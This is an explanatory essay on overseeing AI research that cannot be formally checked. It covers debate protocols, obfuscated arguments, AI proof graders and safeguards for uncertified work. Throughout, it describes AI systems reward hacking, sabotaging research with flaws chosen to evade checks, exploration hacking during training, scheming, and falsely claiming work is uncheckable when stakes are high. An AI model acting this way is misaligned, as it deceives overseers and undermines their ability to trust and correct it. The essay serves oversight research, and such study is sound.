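An overseer without the expertise of the physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could ask a second AI system to look for faults, but would then have to decide which system to believe. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The winner earns a reward in training. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

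The debaters narrow their dispute to a point the judge can check without following the whole argument. Suppose a system claims its lie detector caught every lie in 200 fair test cases. Its opponent replies that the test wasn't fair, because some of the cases also appeared in the detector's training data. The first system says it removed all the duplicates. The opponent then points to case 143, which matches a training example except for two words. The judge only has to compare two short texts, which takes no knowledge of lie detectors.

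In theory, a debate between AI systems with unlimited computing power can lead the judge to the right answer whenever a person could follow each step of some argument for it, even if the whole argument is too long for anyone to read. But real AI systems have limited computing power, so an honest debater may detect that its opponent is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### A flaw that both debaters know about

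Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on a series of debates with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had passed a short reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question, so the physics problems being debated were likely to be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous term and deciding later what it meant. But a dishonest debater could still often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

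They illustrate the problem using prime numbers, which have no factors except one and themselves. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime, and we know this without having found its factors, 3 and 5. Better tests of this kind work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer.

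Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The smaller factor can't exceed the number's square root, so the debater divides everything from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that one of these 1,000 claims must be false, but neither can tell which. A debater who could always pick the right range could divide it into 1,000 smaller ones, pick again, and arrive at the factor after about a hundred rounds.

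The honest debater can only choose a range at random, so it picks the flawed claim 0.1 per cent of the time. Even when it does, the range is still far too large to search, and its odds are the same in the next round. The chance that it picks the flawed claim in both rounds is one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the test deserves more trust than the list of ranges. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and those arguments had no similar weakness.

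They also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and the debater doesn't need to know which. With slightly more elaborate statements, it can divide each assertion again and still have only one false piece in the whole argument. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 pieces, one of which is false.

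### Why not reject such arguments?

An overseer could accept an argument only if the debaters show that it has no flaw. This rule would reject the false claim about the prime number, but also a great many honest arguments.

Suppose an honest debater gives a correct argument with 1,000 necessary steps. Its dishonest opponent says that one step is wrong but that it can't tell which. (Here the critic is the one claiming that the work can't be checked.) The judge checks a random step and finds nothing wrong. But an obfuscated argument with one flawed step in 1,000 would pass the same check 99.9 per cent of the time, so the result raises the odds that the argument is honest by only 0.1 per cent. If 100 different steps pass, the odds rise by about 11 per cent. The judge could check all 1,000, but then the debate would save no work.

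Honest arguments in the physics debates were this long. In some that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. If the doubts are independent, a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 necessary steps should be only 37 per cent sure that all of them are right.

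The honest debater could argue that any flaw would have been easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one is good evidence that none exists. The debater may be right and still fail to persuade the judge, because experts often trust an approach after seeing it work on many similar problems, and they can't turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. An overseer who rejects every doubtful argument therefore avoids accepting flawed ones (soundness) but also rejects many correct ones (low completeness).

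### Asking the critic for probabilities

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules in 2025, called *prover-estimator debate*. The critic only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be wrong, without having to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) corrected an error that three new co-authors had found in the main theorem. A debate runs as follows.

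1. The *prover* answers a question yes or no, and the *estimator* gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The scoring compares the estimator's earlier probability with what its new ones imply. If the prover named the right direction of error, it gains points in proportion to the gap. If it named the wrong direction, it loses them.
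5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The prover also earns a small opening reward if its answer matches the estimator's first opinion.

Now let the prover claim that the 617-digit number is prime. The estimator runs a fast test and gives this a probability close to zero, so the prover misses the opening reward. The prover lists its 1,000 ranges, and the estimator replies that exactly one contains the factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. (Saying only that each range has a 0.1 per cent chance would not be enough. If those chances were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that no range contains a factor, which contradicts the estimator's first answer.)

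The prover can then pick any range and bet that 0.1 per cent is too high. It gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so on average it gains nothing. Betting that 0.1 per cent is too low also gains nothing on average. The prover can gain on average only if it knows something about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *indistinguishability*. On average over many questions, the prover can't compute anything that distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Their proof that suitable probabilities exist starts with even odds everywhere. Whenever the prover can win points, they adjust the probabilities to reduce its advantage. This process must stop after a limited number of corrections, so some estimator can match the prover with only modestly more computing power.

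Nobody can run the process in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. A laboratory would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough estimator. The estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so a real debate could not list 1,000 ranges at once. It would have to split the numbers into a few ranges at a time over many rounds.

### Which true arguments survive?

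A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Given a correct argument with 1,000 necessary steps, it can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that every step is equally likely to be the wrong one. It has then declared the conclusion false, but the probability it gives each step is off by only 0.001, so the prover can gain almost nothing by exposing any one of these errors.

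To prevent this, the honest prover needs a *stable* argument, one that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose the debaters agree that a drug works if most of 99 published studies correctly support it. If 66 studies support it, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong study would change the conclusion, and ρ is 50. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000.

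The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round. An estimator that starts with a lie must later contradict either itself or the human judgement at the end, and the prover then gains more than it has lost so far. The theorem gives two guarantees for a debate of d rounds.

- Completeness: an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
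- Soundness: against any prover there is an estimator, with modestly more computing power, that holds the prover's average score to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin. Here P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and extra computing power shrinks the margin.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a prover that is always right scores at least 1/4,096, while one that is right on 60 per cent of questions scores at most 0.6/4,096 plus the margin. Training therefore favours correct answers, but the difference is so small that detecting it would take something like a thousand debates.

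Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest prover. But an honest prover with only an unstable argument will lose too. The guarantee also applies to averages, so it gives a laboratory a reason to trust the training, but the score in a single debate doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

### Does this solve the practical problem?

Critics of the 2025 version argued that it did little to reduce the practical difficulty. In their view, the problem had always been completeness, because an overseer could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. They also doubted that the new rules would have resolved the physics debates in which the problem first appeared.

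Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their rules will reject some true answers because the prover can find no stable argument for them. But they argue that we should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right. They add that the prover needs only one stable argument, and that training would reward it for finding one.

This reply is convincing where evidence is plentiful, as with the 99 studies, but much AI research has less to draw on. The evaluation of the lie detector, for example, fails if the 200 test cases leaked into the training data, even if everything else went well. A system could make its argument more stable by building several test sets in different ways, provided the sets don't share a fault. That would be good practice anyway, but it takes more work, and some questions depend on a single experiment that nobody has the resources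 to repeat.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents simpler rules that work for the same kinds of problem. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic wins at once if it shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise it randomly picks a subclaim to examine next, with odds that depend on how much each subclaim matters.

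If the prover in the 99-study example says that 66 studies support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over five rounds of similar arguments, the critic has at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of following the lie down to something the judge can check. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would give a 99 per cent chance of catching the lie. That is a lot of debates, but a full search with 99 subclaims in each of five rounds would involve more than 9 billion pieces.

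A debate can therefore expose a flaw that nobody could have pointed to in advance, as long as the argument is stable. A stable argument can reach a false conclusion only if it contains many false claims, so picking claims at random will eventually turn up a false one. The critic can defeat the argument about the 1,000 ranges without finding the factor, by pointing out that a single error would overturn the conclusion. But the same objection defeats a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps.

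This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the earlier one. Honesty is also the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does, which should make training easier. By contrast, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed only that for each prover, some estimator can match it.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit that supports the critics. If debaters can only ask people for verdicts, without knowing how people reach them, no set of rules can find a flaw with much less work than their own rules require, and that work grows in line with ρᵈ. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of unstable arguments, and progress will have to come from knowing more about the subject or the judge. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on messier evidence.

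### What the experiments have found

Most experiments on debate have tested whether it helps a weak judge at all. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Early experiments used questions about long reading passages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that short debates did not make judges more accurate, but that a later test found debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. It also reports that human judges corrected themselves through debate, while weaker AI judges did not. If this holds generally, it is a problem for training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

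Other results are more encouraging about AI judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that in tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy once the judge was above a certain level of ability. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5, which is not much weaker, judged. Debate may work less well when the gap is larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, debate did best of the four, but success rates fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

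Training makes judging harder, because the debaters learn what the judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) compared debate with training a single model on an AI judge's scores, using mathematics problems with known answers (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). As the single model trained, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell, because it had learned to get high scores instead of solving the problems. The paper reports that debate reduced this effect, so accuracy improved along with the judge's scores.

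An earlier 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues had a similar design, and the answers also became more accurate. But the critic learned to win by raising spurious objections that fooled the judge. Debate can evidently protect a judge or give the debaters new ways to exploit it, and these two experiments don't show which to expect on other tasks.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate. They tried to train a prover and an estimator together, but failed. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that gave no information about the truth. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game rewards honesty in theory, gradual training may never lead to the honest strategy.

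Guan and Hou's warning is reasonable, but their test was small. They used a model with about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the prover only every fifth round. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They argue that scale isn't the whole explanation, but a test on one small model can't establish that.

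Researchers generally test debate on tasks with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't measure whether it helped. The results therefore don't show how often obfuscated arguments would arise in open-ended research, or how often a stable argument would be available.

### Could debate show that a research agent is honest?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. After perhaps 12 hours it sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The sketch focuses on the danger of research sabotage, such as faked data, a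 misleading experiment or a false claim in the paper.

The company would use debate to train the agent to give correct answers. It would keep training the agent during use, with debates about both its answers and its individual actions. A version of the model trained as a checker would then debate the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. The argument that this prevents sabotage has four main claims, each with premises that need support.

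| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | It did not avoid winning strategies during training | No reliable way to show this |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | Obfuscated arguments lose | A proof for prover-estimator debate, corrected in 2026 |
| | Small errors in subclaims don't change the result | None offered |
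| | Human judges are not systematically wrong | Trial debates proposed |
| The error rate stays low in use | The continued training works as intended | Depends on the company's set-up |
| A few errors cannot do serious harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks proposed |

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The first gap is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Carlsmith's secret phrase raises the same difficulty. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking, including tests on models deliberately trained to do it, but none is guaranteed to find it. Guan and Hou's experiment suggests that training can also miss the honest strategy even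 when the model isn't deliberately avoiding it, since a model as small as theirs is unlikely to be planning anything.

The premise about human judges may be just as hard to support. If judges always favour a certain kind of claim, a prover can steer the debate towards claims of that kind. The estimator then loses points whether it contradicts the judge or goes along with the bias and contradicts its own earlier answers. On hard-to-supervise tasks, splitting a question into smaller ones helps only if people judge the smaller ones better. Trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers could reveal some biases, but people may make different mistakes when judging AI research.

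Some good research decisions may also be impossible to defend step by step. A researcher who has seen hundreds of experiments may sense which one to run next without being able to justify the choice to a judge. An agent trained through debate could lose the argument for a good choice like this, or learn to prefer choices that are easier to defend.

The fourth claim depends on how much damage one bad action can do. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions while producing a paper, and training holds its error rate to 0.1 per cent. It would then average one bad action per paper. If sabotage required ten, the company would have a comfortable margin, provided that the agent couldn't spread them over several papers. Preventing that is one reason for resetting the data centre. If one bad action is enough, the low error rate offers little protection, and the company has to rely on the debates about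 the finished paper.

The saboteur in the lie-detector example needed only one bad action, leaving a type of lie out of the test. Every statement in its paper could still be true, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking debaters whether a paper contains untrue claims might not catch one that is true but misleading. They would also have debaters argue about the agent's actions while it works. This might reveal the omission, but only if the critic recognised that the missing type of lie belonged in the test.

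## What can an overseer learn about work that has no certificate?

Some work will never get a formal proof, and a debate may not settle whether it is right. An overseer can still collect weaker evidence by checking parts of the work, testing what follows from it, having someone repeat it, looking at the system's track record, or asking another AI system to grade it. All of these checks pass some flawed work and fail some correct work, so a pass only changes the probability of a flaw.

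In the earlier example, 20 of the 44 uncertified results are flawed (45 per cent) and 24 are correct. Suppose a check passes 95 per cent of correct work but also 40 per cent of flawed work. The overseer could run only this check or add a second one with the same pass rates.

| Checks | Flawed results that pass | Correct results that pass | Share flawed among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 24 | 45% |
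| One check | 8 | 22.8 | 26% |
| A second, independent check | 3.2 | 21.7 | 13% |
| A second check that repeats the first | 8 | 22.8 | 26% |
| One check, with flaws selected to pass it | 19 | 22.8 | 45% |

Two checks are independent if the flaws that get past the first are no more likely than other flaws to get past the second. In the last row, flawed work passes as often as correct work, so a pass is no evidence that the work is correct. This could happen if training had rewarded the system for passing the check, or if a saboteur knew what the check looked for. The check would still reject about two results, so it might appear to be working.

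Passing a check multiplies the odds that work is flawed by the ratio of the pass rate for flawed work to the pass rate for correct work. That ratio is 0.42 for the first check and 1 in the last row. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the check passes work with the kinds of flaws this system produces. A rate from an older system may be much too low.

### Checking the parts

People or AI systems may be able to check the pieces of an argument that is too long to check as a whole. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite proofs as short modules in ordinary language, each with stated assumptions, a conclusion and the argument linking them. The model then checked each module separately, assuming that the conclusions of earlier modules were true.

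In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model spotted the mistake once it had the two statements side by side.

Models seem to need this kind of help even with their own work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation.

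Barkallah and colleagues tested their method on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI answers to questions from their own research. GPT-5.5 found 54 per cent of the errors that the referees had reported when it read each proof as a whole, and 66 per cent when it checked the modules. Either way, about three-quarters of its objections matched the referees'. In another test, on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model missed about 40 per cent of the known errors even after eight attempts.

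Checking the parts of an argument can rule out many local slips, but the argument can also fail because of what it leaves out. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight failed proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model. A program matched 16 of the 22 citations to real papers, and the other six were inconclusive. But every proof relied on an important claim it did not justify. In one, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result" and then reasoned correctly from it. A search for phrases of this kind, followed by an AI judge, caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model applied a known result or formula where it did not hold, without using any such phrase.

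Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also describe earlier AI attempts at the First Proof questions. One model showed correctly how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never showed that the separate smoothings fitted together. Another model solved an easier problem than the one it had been given. Somebody therefore has to check that the parts together support the claim. For example, confirming all 200 lie-detector results would not reveal that a type of lie was missing.

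### Testing what follows from the work

Mathematicians sometimes gain confidence in an unproved claim because it leads to good results elsewhere. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. They collected research-level problems from university mathematicians and gathered nine AI-written solutions to each, four correct and five incorrect. A model read one of the solutions and then tried related questions with known answers. The better the model did, the higher the solution scored.

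With GPT-OSS-120B, a correct solution had roughly an 80 per cent chance of outscoring an incorrect one, compared with 71 per cent when the same model simply graded the solutions. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With the larger Qwen3-235B, the benefit was only about two points.

A wrong solution can do well on this test if most of its method is sound. One incorrect solution correctly reduced its problem to counting certain objects, but then counted a different kind of object and answered 170 instead of 11,504. A reader could still learn something useful from the first half. The people who wrote the related questions had also written and solved the original problem, and had been told to make the questions straightforward for anyone who understood it. An overseer may not have such help, and if nobody has solved the problem, it is harder to know which questions a correct solution should help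 with.

An overseer learns more when a consequence of a claim turns out to be false than when it turns out to be true. If the lie detector catches every kind of lie, as the system claims, it must catch a kind that nobody has tried on it yet. One miss would refute the claim, but catching the new kind of lie would rule out only that one weakness.

### Repeating the work

If a second team gets the same result with its own data and code, the first result is unlikely to come from faked data, a programming slip or a lucky sample. But replication doesn't reveal a fault that both teams share. If both tested the lie detector on the same 200 cases, and some of those cases had leaked into the detector's training data, both would get the same misleadingly high score.

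Two AI systems may share more errors than two human teams would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model's answers are used as the key for marking weaker models, the weaker models look more accurate than they are, because they sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. The inflation tends to be larger when both models come from the same company.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a whole body of research. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

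Favourable papers are much weaker evidence of safety if they all depend on a theory that might be wrong. Suppose each paper is sure to be favourable if the next model is safe, and has an even chance of being favourable if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable papers would be 1,024 times as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one. An overseer who initially thought the two equally likely would then put the chance of scheming at 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whatever the model is like. Allowing for that, the ten papers are only about ten times as likely for a safe model, and the chance of scheming is 9 per cent. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure, so the overseer could learn much more from one good test of the theory.

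According to Bowkis and colleagues, research papers can share errors because the same AI system wrote them, because their human reviewers have the same biases, or because the field relies on common assumptions and methods. Some of these connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others involve several papers, and an overseer who compares only two at a time will miss them. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ignored this possibility may fail at the same time.

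Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its success would measure how much information had survived. Condensing the research would help reviewers keep up, but the prediction test measures faithfulness to the original research rather than truth. Ten papers that share a mistaken assumption might be especially easy to condense, so they could score well despite the mistake.

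### The record on questions with known answers

An overseer can also give the system tasks to which the overseer knows the answers and the system doesn't, and count its mistakes. If the system makes no mistakes on 60 such tasks, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on tasks of that kind is below 5 per cent. But it is hard to tell whether uncertified work is of that kind.

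Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of realistic tasks. One is research that people completed after the system's training data ends, so the overseer knows the results but the system doesn't. The other is work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. Non-experts could test an oversight method on this work, and an expert could then check how often it misled them.

A good average record can hide large differences between kinds of work. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of reliably labelled proofs to train a grader. They kept a proof only if five AI judgments, from three different models, all agreed on whether it was correct. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, the model that wrote the proof and the instructions it had. People checked a sample from each group, and Yang and colleagues discarded the whole group if the AI verdicts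 disagreed with the human verdicts too often. Of 30 groups, 12 failed. In the 18 that passed, the AI and human verdicts agreed 94.3 per cent of the time. Unanimous AI verdicts were therefore reliable for only some kinds of proof, and people had to check samples to find out which.

A clean record rules out frequent mistakes on the tasks tested, but it is much weaker evidence against planted flaws, because a saboteur could do honest work whenever it suspected that the overseer knew the answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore also suggest having one team instruct an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. This would show how often planted flaws get past a given review method. An overseer needs that figure to apply the calculation in the first table to a suspected saboteur.

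A system's stated confidence in its work cannot replace a track record. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared models' stated confidence with their results on filling gaps in proofs, and found that overconfidence was common.

### How well do AI systems grade proofs?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI graders accept flawed proofs (missed errors) and reject valid ones (false alarms). It used 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which mathematicians had already judged. The last column below shows what would happen if these graders checked the 44 uncertified results with the same error rates.

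| Grader | Missed errors | False alarms | Share flawed among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 33% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof but accepted most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was much stricter. In 94 of the 95 wrongly rejected proofs that were analysed, it had treated a minor matter, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as serious. It rejected 73 per cent of flawed proofs but gave an explanation that matched the experts' for only 55 per cent, so an author who relied on its comments might repair the wrong step.

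These proofs were unusually hard to grade because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts were uncertain. Graders do better on easier material. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that GPT-5.2 missed only 5 per cent of flawed proofs in a set of olympiad solutions, compared with the 35 per cent in the table. An overseer who judged the grader by its olympiad results would trust it far too much on advanced mathematics.

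A grader's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. When Naik and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a stricter prompt that asked for step-by-step grading, its average accuracy on valid and flawed proofs fell by about 27 percentage points, mainly because it rejected more valid ones. They also noticed that graders can miss errors by repeating the faulty reasoning and finding it convincing, or by supplying a missing argument themselves without noticing that the proof lacks it. One of their better prompts made use of the second habit by asking the grader to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed real repairs.

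Studies of research mathematics have used small samples. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs that experts had judged. An ordinary AI check found the errors in 8 of the 10 flawed proofs, while a stricter step-by-step check failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid ones. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports how often accepted work is right, which is what an overseer most wants to know. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted and found 67 to 83 per cent of them correct, depending on which model had written them.

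AI graders can also penalise honesty. Some problems in *QEDBENCH* (2026) ask for a proof of a false statement. In one case, some AI systems pointed out the mistake and gave a counterexample, and AI graders marked them down for not following instructions. In another, AI graders rewarded invented proofs of a false statement, though human graders had given those proofs zero. A system trained on such grades could learn to hide a problem with the question rather than report it.

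### Does a panel of graders help?

If graders made their mistakes independently, a few repeated checks would catch almost everything. Kong and colleagues trained a grader of their own that rejected 77 per cent of flawed proofs in a single check. When they accepted a proof only if eight separate checks all passed it, the figure rose to 85 per cent. Eight independent checks would have let through fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000, but these let through 15 in 100. The grader was missing largely the same errors each time. (It also tended to approve the same valid proofs, which is why the stricter rule cost only two percentage points in false alarms.)

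Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

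If the correlation stayed the same, no panel, however large, would be worth more than about five independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Those judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, so the figure may not apply to proofs.

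An overseer can still choose how strict a panel of AI judges should be. In Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models graded olympiad proofs. When all three had to approve a proof, human graders judged 85.5 per cent of the approved proofs to be good. When a majority was enough, the panel approved a larger number of flawed proofs but also approved 91.2 per cent of the good ones. The models worked from a correct proof and a marking scheme, which an overseer of uncertified work would not have.

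Giving graders different jobs seems to work better than asking them the same question again. Naik and colleagues found that 12 grading calls using eight different prompts, some written to find particular kinds of fault, did better than 12 calls using the best single prompt.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists everything that might be wrong with a proof, looking at the whole and then at smaller and smaller pieces. It then judges each suspected error separately, several times, and rejects the proof if it confirms that any of them is serious. On research-level proofs, with false alarms limited to 5 per cent, this method rejected 58 per cent of flawed proofs, while repeated voting with the same model rejected 36 per cent. The check in the first table, which rejects 60 per cent of flawed work and 5 per cent of correct work,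 is therefore about as good as this one.

Nie and colleagues also report that their method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they reviewed, although a mistake doesn't always invalidate a paper's main result. Finding errors that a company's own models have missed may require an outside check.

The humans and AI systems that wrote the proofs in the experiments were presumably trying to get them right. A saboteur would choose the flaws that graders are most likely to miss, so graders would probably miss planted flaws more often than they missed errors in the experiments.

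### Testing the plea itself

An overseer can also test the claim that nobody can check the work. The tests described here are proposals based on reasoning, and only indirect evidence supports them.

The simplest approach is to ask the system what would count as a check and how much time and computing it would take. In the lie-detector example, the system said that nobody can yet test the detector on more capable models. It would be more useful to say that somebody could train a stronger model to lie about known facts, and that this would take two weeks and a certain amount of computing time. The overseer could then decide whether the check was worth doing. If the system insists that no check is possible, it should explain why each obvious check would not work. Nie and colleagues found that their models judged a specific alleged error better than a whole proof, so a second system may likewise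 find it easier to judge a specific obstacle than a general claim that the work cannot be checked.

A system that wants to avoid a check could exaggerate how much work the check would take, or mention only the most demanding version. An honest system could also overestimate the work or not know of an easier version. The overseer can therefore ask an independent party, either people or a different AI system, to try to build an easier check.

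If the independent party finds a way to check the work, the claim that it cannot be checked was false, while a failed search makes the claim somewhat more believable. Suppose the overseer thinks the claim has an even chance of being true, and the independent party finds a check 60 per cent of the time when one exists. A failed search then raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 71 per cent. The overseer can estimate the 60 per cent rate by including some tasks with a known check and measuring how often the independent party finds one.

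Finding a check doesn't show that the system was lying when it said its work couldn't be checked, since it may not have thought of that check. But the overseer can now run the check, and the result matters more than whether the system was sincere. The main drawback is the amount of expert time this can take. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with a lot of help from AI, so an overseer could investigate only some of these claims this way.

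The overseer can also test whether the system is more likely to call its work uncheckable when errors would do more harm. Suppose it gives the system 200 comparable tasks and describes a random half as practice and the rest as evidence for a decision to release a model. The system says its work can't be checked on 12 of the practice tasks and 27 of the others. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. Harder tasks can't explain the difference either, because the overseer assigned the descriptions at random.

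A careful system might also admit the limits of its work more readily when the stakes are high. To tell care from evasion, the overseer could assign tasks that it already has a way to check, without telling the system about the check. Any claim that such a task can't be checked is false, so the overseer can compare how often the system makes false claims at high and low stakes. It can also run the check to see whether the work that came with those claims was worse than the rest.

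## Which safeguards limit the harm from flawed work that cannot be checked?

After all these tests, a laboratory will have work that it can neither confirm nor reject, and some of that work will be flawed. The harm from these flaws depends on what the laboratory uses the work for, what its training rewards, how readable the answers are and how often someone examines them closely.

### Limits on use

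One safeguard is to let uncertified work inform a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a model, but not let the decision depend on it. To apply this rule, the laboratory could remove every uncertified result from the argument for release and check whether the remaining evidence is still sufficient. The lie-detector report could still suggest which kinds of lie to test for by hand. But if the only evidence of a new model's honesty is that this detector found no lies, the release depends on the report and has to wait.

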